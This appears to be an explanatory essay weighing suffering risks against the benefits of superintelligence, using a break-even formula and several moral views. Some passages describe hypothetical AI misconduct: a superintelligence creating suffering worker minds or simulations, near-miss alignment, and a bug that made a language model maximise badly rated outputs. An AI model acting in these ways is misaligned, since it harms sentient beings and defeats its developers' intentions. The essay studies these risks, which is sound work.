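# Suffering Risk, Moral Uncertainty and the Case for Forgoing Superintelligence

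## The choice and the views that judge it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. People who think about its long-term effects usually compare a future in which it helps civilization flourish for a very long time with one in which it causes human extinction. Some also fear a third future, in which vast numbers of minds suffer. Because of that possibility, the decision whether to build superintelligence depends partly on how much happiness, if any, makes up for a given amount of suffering. Philosophers have long disagreed about this, and a person who has read them all may still be unsure. This state is called moral uncertainty, and a small literature deals with how to act under it.

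### The options and their outcomes

Building means that somebody creates a superintelligence sooner or later, whatever precautions they take. Relinquishment means that humanity permanently forgoes creating one. Most proposals to stop AI development ask for less than relinquishment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, describes a global halt that might last centuries, but the halt is meant to allow time to solve safety problems. If a halt ends with somebody creating a superintelligence, it counts as building.

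Suppose that building superintelligence leads to a flourishing future with probability 0.60, to extinction with probability 0.38 and to astronomical suffering with probability 0.02. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, values these outcomes at +1, 0 and −1, and relinquishment at about 0. All of these numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Relinquishment is valued at zero, even though billions of people would go on living, because the future it is compared with is so much larger. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. Compared with a future of that size, whatever happens on one planet is negligible. The zero therefore assumes that value keeps growing in proportion to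 the number of lives, and that humanity would never reach that size without superintelligence.

An s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. There are three main routes to it.

The suffering could be a by-product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes trillions of artificial minds doing computational labor under terrible conditions because that is the efficient way to get the work done. It could also come from conflict. A superintelligence might create suffering minds, or threaten to create them, to extort concessions from an opponent who cares about suffering. Or it could come from malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, describes sadistic or vengeful rulers who secure stable power and then use advanced technology to hurt people indefinitely.

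Real futures would not fit neatly into three outcomes. *Risks of astronomical suffering* includes a case in which an AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations, combining extinction with astronomical suffering. A happy future can also contain a miserable minority. Sotala and Gloor distinguish futures in which a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly from futures in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones, either at some moment or over all of time. In the example, −1 stands for a future that is bad on balance over all of time, and +1 for a future with no serious suffering. Assuming that the +1 future has no serious suffering is generous, and this assumption matters most to the people who care most about suffering.

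### The views

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. They give suffering a weight, w, of 1, so one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering. People accept the view because it is impartial (a life counts the same wherever and whenever someone lives it) and because any other exchange rate can look arbitrary. In the example, building is worth 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 to a classical utilitarian, well above relinquishment.

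Suffering-focused views give the prevention of suffering primary or particular importance. The simplest kind raises the weight on suffering, w, perhaps to 10 or 100, which makes building worth 0.60 − 0.02w. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) supports the general idea with a choice between creating a million happy beings on an empty planet and rescuing a thousand miserable beings on another. Many people would go to the miserable planet first, even though they could create a thousand times as many beings as they could rescue.

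But that intuition is hard to turn into a weight. Some people infer from it the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who holds this view may care a lot about the happiness of people already alive and still give almost no value to the +1, because nearly everyone in the flourishing future would be newly created.

Strict negative utilitarians hold that only suffering counts and that we should minimize it. One reason to accept this is the view, rooted in Buddhism and Epicureanism, that a mind free of craving lacks nothing and pleasure is valuable only because it removes craving. If so, an empty universe lacks nothing either. Under strict negative utilitarianism, building superintelligence has a value of −0.02, so relinquishment is the better choice. The usual objection is that extinction would then be better than an ordinary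 world with some pain, which most people find hard to believe.

On a lexical view, happiness counts, but no amount of it can offset certain kinds or amounts of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay describes a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. A person who would choose death, and thinks longer bliss would make no difference, has a reason to accept a lexical view. No finite w represents this position. In the example, someone who holds it relinquishes, because building carries a 2% chance of suffering that nothing could offset, and relinquishment is assumed to carry none. Some people would accept the torture for the forty years of bliss, and the essay replies that a trade people accept for themselves may not be one to impose on others. Another difficulty is that a lexical view needs a threshold, so enough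 happiness could offset one pain but no amount could offset another that is only slightly worse.

On the common-sense view, a good future of modest size already achieves most of what matters. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist quoted in the same essay, compares the world to a painting. He would very much like the dirt cleaned off it, but he suspects that continually enlarging the canvas would stop adding much. People often combine this view with a limit on what anyone may impose on others, such as a duty not to expose other beings to foreseeable and terrible risks that bring them no benefit. Those who hold the common-sense view reject the first assumption behind assigning relinquishment a value of zero, because they think an Earth-sized good future captures most of the available value. To represent their view, the calculation needs a value function with an upper limit.

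### Weight and credence

A weight describes what a person believes about suffering, and a credence describes how sure the person is of that belief. People easily confuse the two, and a statement such as "I lean towards thinking that suffering matters much more than happiness" could express a high weight, a middling credence or both. Suppose Ana is certain that w = 40, while Ben gives 40% credence to w = 40 and 60% to classical utilitarianism.

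- Ana: 0.60 − 0.02 × 40 = −0.20, so she relinquishes.
- Ben: 0.40 × (−0.20) + 0.60 × 0.58 = +0.268, so he builds.

Ben's figure is the average value of building under his two views. It assumes that the flourishing future is worth the same +1 under both, an assumption that philosophers dispute. He would also build if he acted only on the view he finds more likely.

Under this assumption, Ben acts exactly like someone who is certain of a weight of 16.6, his average weight (0.60 − 0.02 × 16.6 is again 0.268). Doubt still has to be distinguished from a milder weight, because lexical views have no finite weight to put into the average. If Ben treated a lexical view as having an infinite weight, a credence of one in a million in that view would determine his choice, whatever else he believed.

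### From suffering to not building

The most explicit argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Beckers, in *AAAI*, and he aims it at the creation of a conscious AI. He does not claim that its premises are true. He argues that people who already worry about both superintelligence and AI suffering hold beliefs that commit them to a ban. He sets out four assumptions:

1. Some quantifiable, mental and human properties are ones that an AI can have.
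2. If an AI can have such a property, it can have it to a degree far beyond the human level.
3. Intelligence is one of these properties.
4. Suffering is another.

He adds what he calls a minimal utilitarian outlook. On this outlook, utilities capture certain quantifiable and objective features of morality, and all else being equal, we have a duty to create more utility rather than less. He leaves open whether utilities capture everything that matters.

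The first three assumptions imply that superintelligence is possible. The first, second and fourth imply that "supersuffering" is possible, meaning suffering far beyond what any human could undergo. Beckers thinks that anyone who accepts the first conclusion has no good reason to reject the second. If anything, suffering scales more easily, because two identical agents need not be more intelligent together than one alone, but two agents under torture suffer more than one.

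He then considers three reasons for running the risk anyway. The first is that everything humanity does might lead to extreme suffering. Beckers replies that people can certainly avoid supersuffering in AIs by not trying to create one, whereas no acceptable strategy, meaning one that isn't certain to cause human extinction, rules out extreme human suffering in the far future. The second reason is that AIs might feel equally extreme pleasure. He replies that causing a given degree of suffering deserves more blame than causing the same degree of pleasure deserves praise, and that this moral asymmetry grows with the degree. The third reason is the benefit to humanity. He replies that an AI's suffering counts equally with a human's, that the possible amounts of it far exceed any near-term human gain, and that people might flourish just as well without AI.

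The reply about pleasure is the weak point. Beckers infers from the asymmetry that continuing to develop AI carries more expected blame than stopping, without comparing probabilities. A person with w = 10 fully satisfies his principle that suffering counts for more than pleasure and that the gap grows with the amount. Yet in the running example that person values building at 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 and goes ahead. The argument therefore works only if the asymmetry is large or supersuffering is not much less likely than extreme pleasure, and Beckers establishes neither. He does concede that a strict utilitarian could reject the asymmetry altogether.

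His ban also differs from relinquishment because it would permit a superintelligence without consciousness and forbid a conscious AI of ordinary intelligence. At one point he compares continuing AI research with stopping all of it, but he concludes only that humanity should not attempt to create a conscious AI. He would withdraw the ban if someone found a method certain to avoid supersuffering.

Sotala and Gloor also start from concern about suffering, but they do not conclude that superintelligence should be banned. They argue that it could either prevent astronomical suffering or cause it, and they describe three ways it could cause such suffering. A superintelligence might build worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an effective way to steer behavior, and if it were indifferent to suffering it would have no reason to look for a kinder design. It might run simulations detailed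 enough to contain conscious people or animals, use them for research and then delete them. Or its designers might get human values mostly right with one disastrous flaw. Such a near miss could be worse than a complete miss, since an AI with no interest in minds has less reason to fill the universe with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide mentions a harmless precedent in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug made it maximize them.

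Superintelligence might prevent severe suffering that could occur without it. People could still create digital minds, and if anxious or unhappy ones were the most productive, competition would favor them even if nobody liked the result. New technology could also let people keep prisoners alive under endless punishment, or fill vast games with sentient characters made for players to hurt. Sotala and Gloor think that a superintelligence with good values could stop all of this once it held power over everyone else, and that no other route to such control looks likely soon. They recommend work on aligning AI with human values, along with fail-safes to keep a failed system from causing the worst outcomes. The guide is less confident about alignment, which could also give a cruel ruler a more obedient tool, or produce near misses in some cases where an AI would otherwise have missed human values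 completely.

Their account gives reason to doubt the example's assumption that relinquishment carries no s-risk. If relinquishment carried the same 0.02 as building, the suffering terms would cancel, building would be 0.60 ahead at every finite weight, and a strict negative utilitarian would have no preference. The decision depends on how much building changes the probability of astronomical suffering, and building could in principle reduce it.

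Prominent proposals of 2025 and 2026 to stop superintelligence cite extinction and loss of human control rather than suffering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which is relinquishment at least within the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their reasons concern loss of human control, and in a statement carried by Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders calls AI an existential threat. Some campaigners may still support a ban because of suffering but might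 find extinction easier to explain to the public.

Writers of these years who argue from suffering mostly want to keep AI from becoming conscious. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) revives a 2021 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. He proposed it because such research could lead to an explosion of artificial suffering. But Metzinger also holds, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports, that a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and cannot recognize those states as mere representations. On this view, engineers could remove the risk without stopping their research by reliably preventing any one of these conditions.

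*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) takes up that idea and proposes architectures that would count as non-conscious under leading theories of consciousness, partly because AI suffering might one day be vast. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes a similar position in the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). He considers building conscious AI reckless but still wants to build superintelligence. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop AI development until developers could design it out.

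If non-conscious designs work, they prevent the AI itself from suffering, which removes most of Beckers's case. They do less to prevent the other routes to suffering, because a superintelligence that felt nothing could still run simulations full of minds that suffer, or serve a ruler who enjoys hurting people.

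## How much weight on suffering tips a single view

In the running example, a person who gives suffering a weight of 10 builds superintelligence, and Ana, who gives it a weight of 40, relinquishes it. The break-even weight, w*, at which building and relinquishment are equally good, is somewhere between 10 and 40. Someone who is certain of one moral view, and can put a number on the weight it gives suffering, only has to compare that number with w*.

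### The formula

Let H be the expected happiness under an option: the happiness in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and added up. Let S be the expected suffering, worked out the same way. A view with suffering weight w gives the option a value of H − wS, so building beats relinquishment when

H(build) − w × S(build) > H(relinquish) − w × S(relinquish).

Collecting the happiness on one side and the suffering on the other gives

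H(build) − H(relinquish) > w × [S(build) − S(relinquish)].

If building adds suffering, the bracket is positive and we can divide by it. The break-even weight is then

w* = extra expected happiness from building ÷ extra expected suffering from building.

Relinquishment is better than building when the weight on suffering, w, exceeds the threshold w*. In the example, building adds 0.60 of happiness and 0.02 of suffering, so w* is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. At that weight, building is worth 0.60 − 0.02 × 30 = 0, the same as relinquishment.

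If building adds happiness but no expected suffering, relinquishment does not win, however much weight suffering gets. If building adds suffering but no happiness, relinquishment wins at every positive weight.

The 0.38 probability of extinction doesn't appear in the formula because extinction counts as zero. It matters only by taking probability away from the flourishing future. Suppose extinction had a probability of 0.90, flourishing 0.08 and astronomical suffering 0.02. Then w* would be 4, and a classical utilitarian, who gives suffering a weight of 1, would still build superintelligence. This startling verdict comes from valuing everything that could happen on Earth at about zero.

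*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) contains the closest published rule to this one. It compares a person's N-ratio, the importance of reducing bad things relative to increasing good ones, with their E-ratio, the amount of good they expect in the future relative to bad. The person has more reason to prevent extinction the further their E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, and more reason to reduce s-risks or otherwise improve the quality of the future the further it falls below. In the example, the E-ratio of building is 30 to 1, which equals w* because relinquishment adds no good or bad. The two numbers differ once relinquishment has astronomical consequences of its own, since w* depends on the difference between the options.

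### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes only one assumption in the example. If that assumption is the probability of an outcome when superintelligence is built, the probability of extinction also changes to keep the total at 100%.

| Change | Extra happiness | Extra suffering | w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 |
| Astronomical suffering has a probability of 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.001 | 600 |
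| Astronomical suffering has a probability of 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Flourishing has a probability of 30% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 1% of the flourishing future is itself suffering | 0.594 | 0.026 | about 23 |
| Relinquishment carries a 1% chance of equal suffering | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Relinquishment carries a 2% chance of equal suffering | 0.60 | 0 | none |

The probability of astronomical suffering affects w* the most, because people could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of 100. Dividing this probability by ten multiplies w* by ten, and so does dividing the amount of suffering in the bad future by ten. The example assumes that the bad future contains as much suffering as the good one contains happiness. If it contained only a tenth as much, w* would be 300.

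If the probability of flourishing is fixed at 60%, a person who gives suffering a weight of w would favor forgoing superintelligence when the probability of astronomical suffering exceeds 0.60 / w. That threshold is 6% for a weight of 10 and 0.6% for a weight of 100. For a classical utilitarian, whose weight is 1, it is 60%, which the risk can't reach because flourishing leaves only 40% for all other outcomes. A classical utilitarian who accepts the 60% estimate for flourishing can therefore ignore s-risks in this decision, but someone with a weight between 10 and 100 needs to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%.

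The row with suffering inside the flourishing future drops the generous assumption that such a future contains no serious suffering. If 99% of its inhabitants are happy and 1% are as miserable as those in the bad future, expected happiness falls to 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594 and expected suffering rises to 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.026. The miserable 1% raises expected suffering by 30% because the flourishing future is thirty times as likely as the bad one.

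That minority also limits how high w* can go. Even if engineers removed all risk of the bad future, w* would rise only to 0.594 / 0.006 = 99. Above a weight of 99, the "flourishing" future is itself worse than nothing, so making it more likely counts against building.

The last two rows correct for the risk of suffering under relinquishment. If that risk is 1%, building adds only one percentage point, so w* doubles. At 2% building adds no risk, and at 3% it would reduce expected suffering, so the more a person cared about suffering, the more strongly they would favor building. The correction should include both the suffering that people might cause without a superintelligence and any suffering elsewhere in the universe that a benevolent superintelligence would have relieved. Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author, thinks there is unlikely to be much suffering elsewhere, because the observable universe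 looks empty.

An estimate that includes suffering under relinquishment should include happiness too, because a humanity that could fill space with misery without superintelligence could presumably also fill it with happiness. If relinquishment had a 1% chance of astronomical suffering and a 30% chance of flourishing, building would add 0.30 of happiness and 0.01 of suffering, and w* would be back at 30. Including suffering under relinquishment therefore raises w* only to the extent that relinquishment carries a larger share of building's suffering than of its happiness.

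### What a weight of 30 means

The weight on suffering is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering, with both units defined by intensity and duration. If a unit is one person feeling good, or equally intensely bad, for an hour, then a weight of 30 means that it takes thirty hours of that happiness to offset one hour of that suffering.

Althaus suggests a survey question that estimates this weight by comparing whole lives. Respondents imagine that they could create a world in which X people live in a utopia and 100 people suffer extremely, and they give the smallest X for which they would create it. If each utopian life contains as much happiness as each wretched life contains suffering, an answer of 3,000 corresponds to a weight of 30. Without that condition, we can infer little about the weight from the answer. Althaus also warns that the same person may give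 very different answers for different evils. Someone might demand many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for a single good hour.

A claim about the intensity of suffering belongs in the amounts of suffering and happiness, though it is easily mistaken for a moral weight. Suppose Clara believes that the worst suffering is ten times as intense as the best happiness, and that the two matter equally at equal intensity. Her first belief is about how minds work, so it changes the amounts. The bad future now contains ten times as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, the expected suffering is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, and w* falls to 3. Her second belief sets her weight at 1, so building is worth 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

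Clara could instead leave the amounts as they were and express the same belief as a weight of 10. Building is again worth 0.60 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.40. But if she raises the amounts and also uses a weight of 10, she counts the belief twice and gives suffering an effective weight of 100. Building is then worth 0.60 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.40, so she mistakenly relinquishes instead of building.

Many arguments for a high weight make this mistake easy because they rely on describing how terrible torture feels. Gloor thinks that a lot of people, on introspection, would agree that suffering is stronger than happiness within the limits of human biology, and he describes two ways to read this. On the first, selection pressure was stronger against animals that could give themselves endless pleasure than against animals that could torture themselves, so great pleasure is rare only because of how our bodies evolved.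 If so, engineers might close the gap in digital minds, and the tenfold difference should be left out of a calculation about the far future. On the second, even perfected happiness would lack the moral urgency of extreme suffering, which is a reason for a higher w.

Intuitions about the happiness side of the ratio are also distorted. *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* describes an imaginary machine that delivers the raw feeling of happiness or suffering with no life around it. The suffering may seem just as bad as before, while the happiness seems much less good. Perhaps people had been counting friendship and meaning, which a utilitarian who counts only feelings should leave out, or perhaps they can't imagine how good the bare feeling would be.

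All of this assumes that amounts of happiness and suffering can be compared. In *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, Knutsson (2016) explains that this requires a single scale for both, with a zero point, on which it makes sense to call one person's happiness twice the size of another's suffering. Measurements on that scale must also be factual, with no value judgment by the person making them. One candidate for the unit, which goes back to the economist Edgeworth, is the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice. In a companion essay, *Measuring Happiness and Suffering*, Knutsson (2016) reports that economists mostly reject measurement of this kind and that philosophers are somewhat more hopeful.

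In a short video, Benthamite answers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that no natural units exist by defining units in terms of brains built from a fixed number of elementary particles. The happiest possible brain of that size has one unit of happiness, and the most miserable has one unit of suffering. This gives an exchange rate, but the units equate physical resources rather than intensity. If the miserable brain felt ten times as much as the happy one, Clara would report a rate of 10 in these units, although she thinks that equally intense feelings matter equally. Anyone who uses another person's weight therefore has to use the same units that person did.

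Knutsson doubts that the facts can be separated from the values. He largely accepts an objection described by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, on which calling a pain more intense than a pleasure just means that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. Knutsson also quotes Derek Parfit, who uses "greater" in a similar way. In Parfit's sense, a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither, as when the view from a summit is worth the cold. If amounts work like that, every moral view has a weight of 1 by definition, and a person who seems to have a weight of 30 just judges that the same situation contains more suffering. Knutsson points out that this problem is not specific to suffering-focused views, since "equal weight" also needs a common scale.

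We can still make the decision despite the objection if we drop the units. If we set extinction aside, the odds in the example are 30 to 1 in favor of the good future over the bad one. A person who would be indifferent between that gamble and having neither future is at the break-even point, whatever mix of fact and value their judgment rests on. The gamble brings in attitudes to risk, which the formula leaves out, but it has the advantage that people must say which two futures they are comparing. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* reports a survey in which respondents wanted considerably more happiness than suffering even at equal stated intensity, which is some sign that people give suffering a moral weight beyond its intensity.

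### Views without a finite weight

If suffering has a finite weight, however high, a large enough amount of happiness can still justify any amount of it. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, considers a cosmic population of 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy. The other 10^24 live lives full of extreme suffering, far more of it than Earth could physically hold. The happy people outnumber them by about 100 million to one. If each happy life is as good as each suffering life is bad, even someone who gives suffering a million times the weight of happiness would approve of this population. The formula depends only on ratios, so the absolute number of suffering lives makes no difference. Someone who thinks that nothing could justify 10^24 such lives needs a view that doesn't rely on a finite weight.

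Setting w to infinity doesn't represent strict negative utilitarianism, because every option with any chance of suffering would then be infinitely bad. A 2% risk would rank no better than a 10% risk, whereas a strict negative utilitarian prefers the 2% risk.

We can write the value of an option as an ordered pair and compare the second entries only if the first are equal. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) uses such pairs for a view that ranks higher pleasures above lower ones. For suffering, the first entry is expected suffering with a minus sign, and the second is expected happiness. Building is (−0.02, 0.60) and relinquishment is (0, 0). Relinquishment wins on the first entry, so the 0.60 doesn't affect the result. It would still win if building carried a one-in-a-billion risk of suffering.

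If relinquishment also carried a 2% risk, the first entries would tie, and a person with a lexical view would compare the second entries and build. A strict negative utilitarian has no second entry, though Mogensen notes that one could let well-being break ties. If relinquishment carried a 3% risk, both would build. Neither person needs w*, but both need to know which option leads to less suffering, and that can be harder to establish than a rough ratio.

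The example rounds the suffering that relinquishment leaves on Earth to zero. This rounding also matters near a tie, because that suffering is enough to settle a comparison between two equal risks. Human extinction would not remove all of it. Mogensen points out that critics who make the familiar charge that negative utilitarians must welcome human extinction overlook the animals that would go on suffering without us.

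Many lexical views apply only above a threshold. Southan's summary of another Mogensen paper, *The weight of suffering*, describes one that sets the threshold at some level of suffering over a whole lifetime. On such a view, only lives with more suffering than that go into the first entry. Milder suffering goes into the second entry with an ordinary weight, so if the miserable 1% of the flourishing future were merely unhappy, the calculation with w would still apply to them.

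### Downside-focused views

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about very good futures. These labels describe what a view recommends in practice, so a view can move from one category to the other while its moral principles stay the same. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks there is much more happiness to create in the future than suffering to prevent. He says it would be downside-focused if the future looked very bad and attempts to create vast happiness were almost sure to fail. The same change occurs in the example when flourishing has a probability of 5% and astronomical suffering 10%, since w* is then 0.5 and a classical utilitarian relinquishes.

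On his account, strict negative utilitarianism and lexical views are downside-focused. Views that put a finite weight on suffering are downside-focused only if that weight is high enough to outweigh the greater ease of creating happiness. His rough cut-off is a weight of 100, or perhaps 1,000 to be cautious, for extreme suffering compared with the best achievable happiness, though he says people can legitimately disagree about it.

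Gloor's cut-off concerns where to direct effort, whereas w* concerns the choice between building and relinquishing. For someone with a weight of 20, building is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, so they should build. Cutting the risk of astronomical suffering from 2% to 1% is worth 0.20 to them, while raising the chance of flourishing from 60% to 61% is worth 0.01. They should therefore spend their effort on preventing suffering, unless reducing that risk by a percentage point is more than twenty times as hard as raising the chance of flourishing by one. Conversely, someone with a weight of 50 relinquishes in the example but falls below Gloor's cut-off.

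Views on which creating happy people has little value are downside-focused almost by default. On these views, the value of the extra happiness from building superintelligence shrinks towards zero, and w* shrinks with it. Gloor allows that a view concerned only with existing people might still be upside-focused if they could live extremely long and happy lives and the danger to them was small enough.

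Mogensen gives a reason to doubt the default itself. People who hold the Asymmetry usually infer that a future with both happy and miserable lives must be worse than no future. He asks us to compare three worlds:

- One person exists, at a welfare level of 5.
- That person exists at 5, together with two others at 1 each.
- That person exists at 5, together with the same two others, now at −1 and 5.

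The third world is plausibly better than the second, since one of the newcomers gains more than the other loses. By the Asymmetry, the first world is not better than the second, because adding two lives worth living doesn't make a world worse. If the first world were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, so it can't be better than the third. Yet the third world differs from the first only by one happy life and one miserable one. If Mogensen is right, someone who holds the Asymmetry can't simply count happy lives as zero and miserable lives as losses, and the formula doesn't settle what they should do. Nor does the argument show that they should build superintelligence, because by the same reasoning neutral lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones.

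## Evidence for the probabilities, weights and credences

The break-even weight of 30 comes from invented numbers. To calculate a real one, a person has to estimate how likely an astronomically bad future is, how much suffering it would contain, and how much happiness to set against it. They can then compare the result with their own weight on suffering or, if they are unsure of that weight, spread their credence over several views. The evidence for all of this is weak, and it is weakest for the probability of astronomical suffering, which affects the break-even weight the most.

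### How likely astronomical suffering is

Writers who discuss the probability of s-risks mostly compare it with that of human extinction and give no number. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than extinction. Others have argued that s-risks in general are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Both claims could be true, since the first covers only the worst cases. The Center's older article, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), says that people often underestimate such scenarios. These are the personal judgements of a few specialists, and no data support them.

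The guide gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But people have already used technology in ways that vastly increased suffering as a side effect. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to keep human-caused suffering from growing would have been badly wrong. Factory farming makes mass suffering through indifference believable, but a single precedent is not enough to estimate how often to expect it.

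Surveys of AI researchers cover a related question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a poll by the research group AI Impacts, in which half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. If others declined for the same reason, the estimates are probably too high.

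We could estimate an s-risk by multiplying the probability that humans lose control of AI by the share of those futures that contain astronomical suffering. If the probability of losing control is 5%, an overall risk of 2% requires astronomical suffering in 40% of those futures, assuming it has no other source. In the running example, extinction and astronomical suffering have a combined probability of 40%, so a 2% risk requires astronomical suffering in only one in twenty of the bad outcomes. Any figure for this share is guesswork, and the calculation leaves out suffering caused by cruel or careless humans who stay in control of their AI.

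Estimates of the probability of astronomical suffering also depend on how it is defined. If it means far more suffering than Earth has ever held, a civilization spread over many galaxies could produce it and still be very good on balance. In Vinding's imagined population of 10^32 people, the 10^24 wretched ones easily meet the definition, yet they are only one person in 100 million. Suppose 60% of all futures were flourishing, half of those contained a wretched minority of that size, and nothing worse happened. Someone who entered this as a 30% risk of the −1 future would get a w* of 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, when the correct figure is about 200 million. Estimates of "the probability of s-risks" are therefore of little use in the formula unless they also specify the amount of suffering.

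### How much suffering a bad future would contain

In the example, every bad future is equally bad. Vinding argues that we should instead expect future suffering to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme events account for much of the total, as a few enormous wars account for much of the death toll from war. The guide makes a similar assumption when it recommends concentrating on worst cases. In its model, steering from the worst futures to a middling one would prevent many times more suffering than steering from a middling future to one with no suffering.

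Suppose the 2% risk in the example covers bad futures of three sizes, measured against the happiness of the flourishing future:

| Amount of suffering | Probability | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 0.00016 |
| 0.1 | 0.32% | 0.00032 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.00080 |
| All three | 2% | 0.00128 |

The break-even weight, w*, is now 0.60 / 0.00128, or about 470. The largest size makes up 4% of the risk but over 60% of the expected suffering. Suppose we add a fourth size, with suffering ten times as great as the happiness in the flourishing future, and give it a probability of 0.016% (about 1 in 6,000). Expected suffering then rises to 0.00288 and w* falls to about 210. We can therefore learn little about w* from a typical bad future, and including a scenario that most people would leave out can halve it. There is a separate dispute about whether such small probabilities should count.

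Likewise, if a few extraordinarily good futures hold most of the expected happiness, leaving them out makes w* too low. The fat-tail argument favors relinquishment only if the bad tail is fatter than the good one.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the ethics of digital minds, asked whether pleasure and pain take the same amount of energy to produce. Gloor raises the possibility that pain is stronger than pleasure in animals only because of how they evolved. If so, there is no obvious reason why a given amount of energy should produce more pain than pleasure in minds that engineers design freely. If it produces equal amounts of each, a future optimized for happiness and a future of the same size optimized for suffering would roughly balance, as +1 and −1 do in the example. If the same energy produced ten times as much pain as pleasure, w* would fall from 30 to 3.

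Whether happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce matters most if someone is trying to produce as much of either as possible. A flourishing future might consist of people who want friendship, art and children, and who get far less happiness from their resources than a designer of blissful minds would. Astronomical suffering that arises as a by-product would be inefficient in the same way, since the owner of a factory with suffering workers wants the work done. The amounts of happiness and suffering therefore depend on what future agents want as well as on the resources that minds require. People seem to try to create happiness much more often than they try to create misery, which is one of the better reasons to expect the distribution of outcomes to have a fatter tail on the good side.

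### Whether the future is good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, conclude that a future with humanity would probably be better than one without it. Their main reason is that our descendants will tend to have values that people today would endorse on reflection, including concern for the welfare of sentient beings, and the technology to act on them. Even on suffering-focused views, they think it also counts in humanity's favor that humans might settle space in place of others who would do it much worse, and might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They add that work against extinction tends to reduce other catastrophes and encourage global cooperation.

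They begin by extrapolating from the present world, though they doubt that this is the best way to forecast the far future. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, supplies numbers for this. Gallup asked people in most of the world's countries to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Between 2005 and mid-2011 the average answer was 5.3. If we treat step 5 as neutral and each step away from it as one unit, Contestabile's distribution of the answers gives about 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. A future like the present would then have a break-even weight of about 1.5, compared with 30 in the example.

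That figure has serious weaknesses. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that a score below the midpoint does not mean that suffering dominates a person's life. If he is right, the ratio is too low. Contestabile replies that people who give such scores typically report considerable distress, and that the poll underrepresents the homeless, the displaced and the severely ill. The poll also leaves out animals. Still, the gap between 1.5 and 30 shows how much the example relies on the future being better than the present.

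Brauner and Grosse-Holz drew at least two long replies: Anthony DiGiovanni's *A longtermist critique* and, later, *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues.

DiGiovanni grants that reducing extinction risk is probably good on utilitarian views that give suffering little extra weight. He mostly disagrees about what follows on other views, but he also disputes the forecast. People who come to care about farm animals may still ignore artificial minds, which are even harder for humans to empathize with. A very good future may also need many conditions to hold at once, while a very bad one may need only a few. If flourishing requires five independent conditions and each has a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9^5, or 59%, close to the 60% in the example. If each has a 70% chance, the probability of flourishing is 17%, and w* drops from 30 to about 8.

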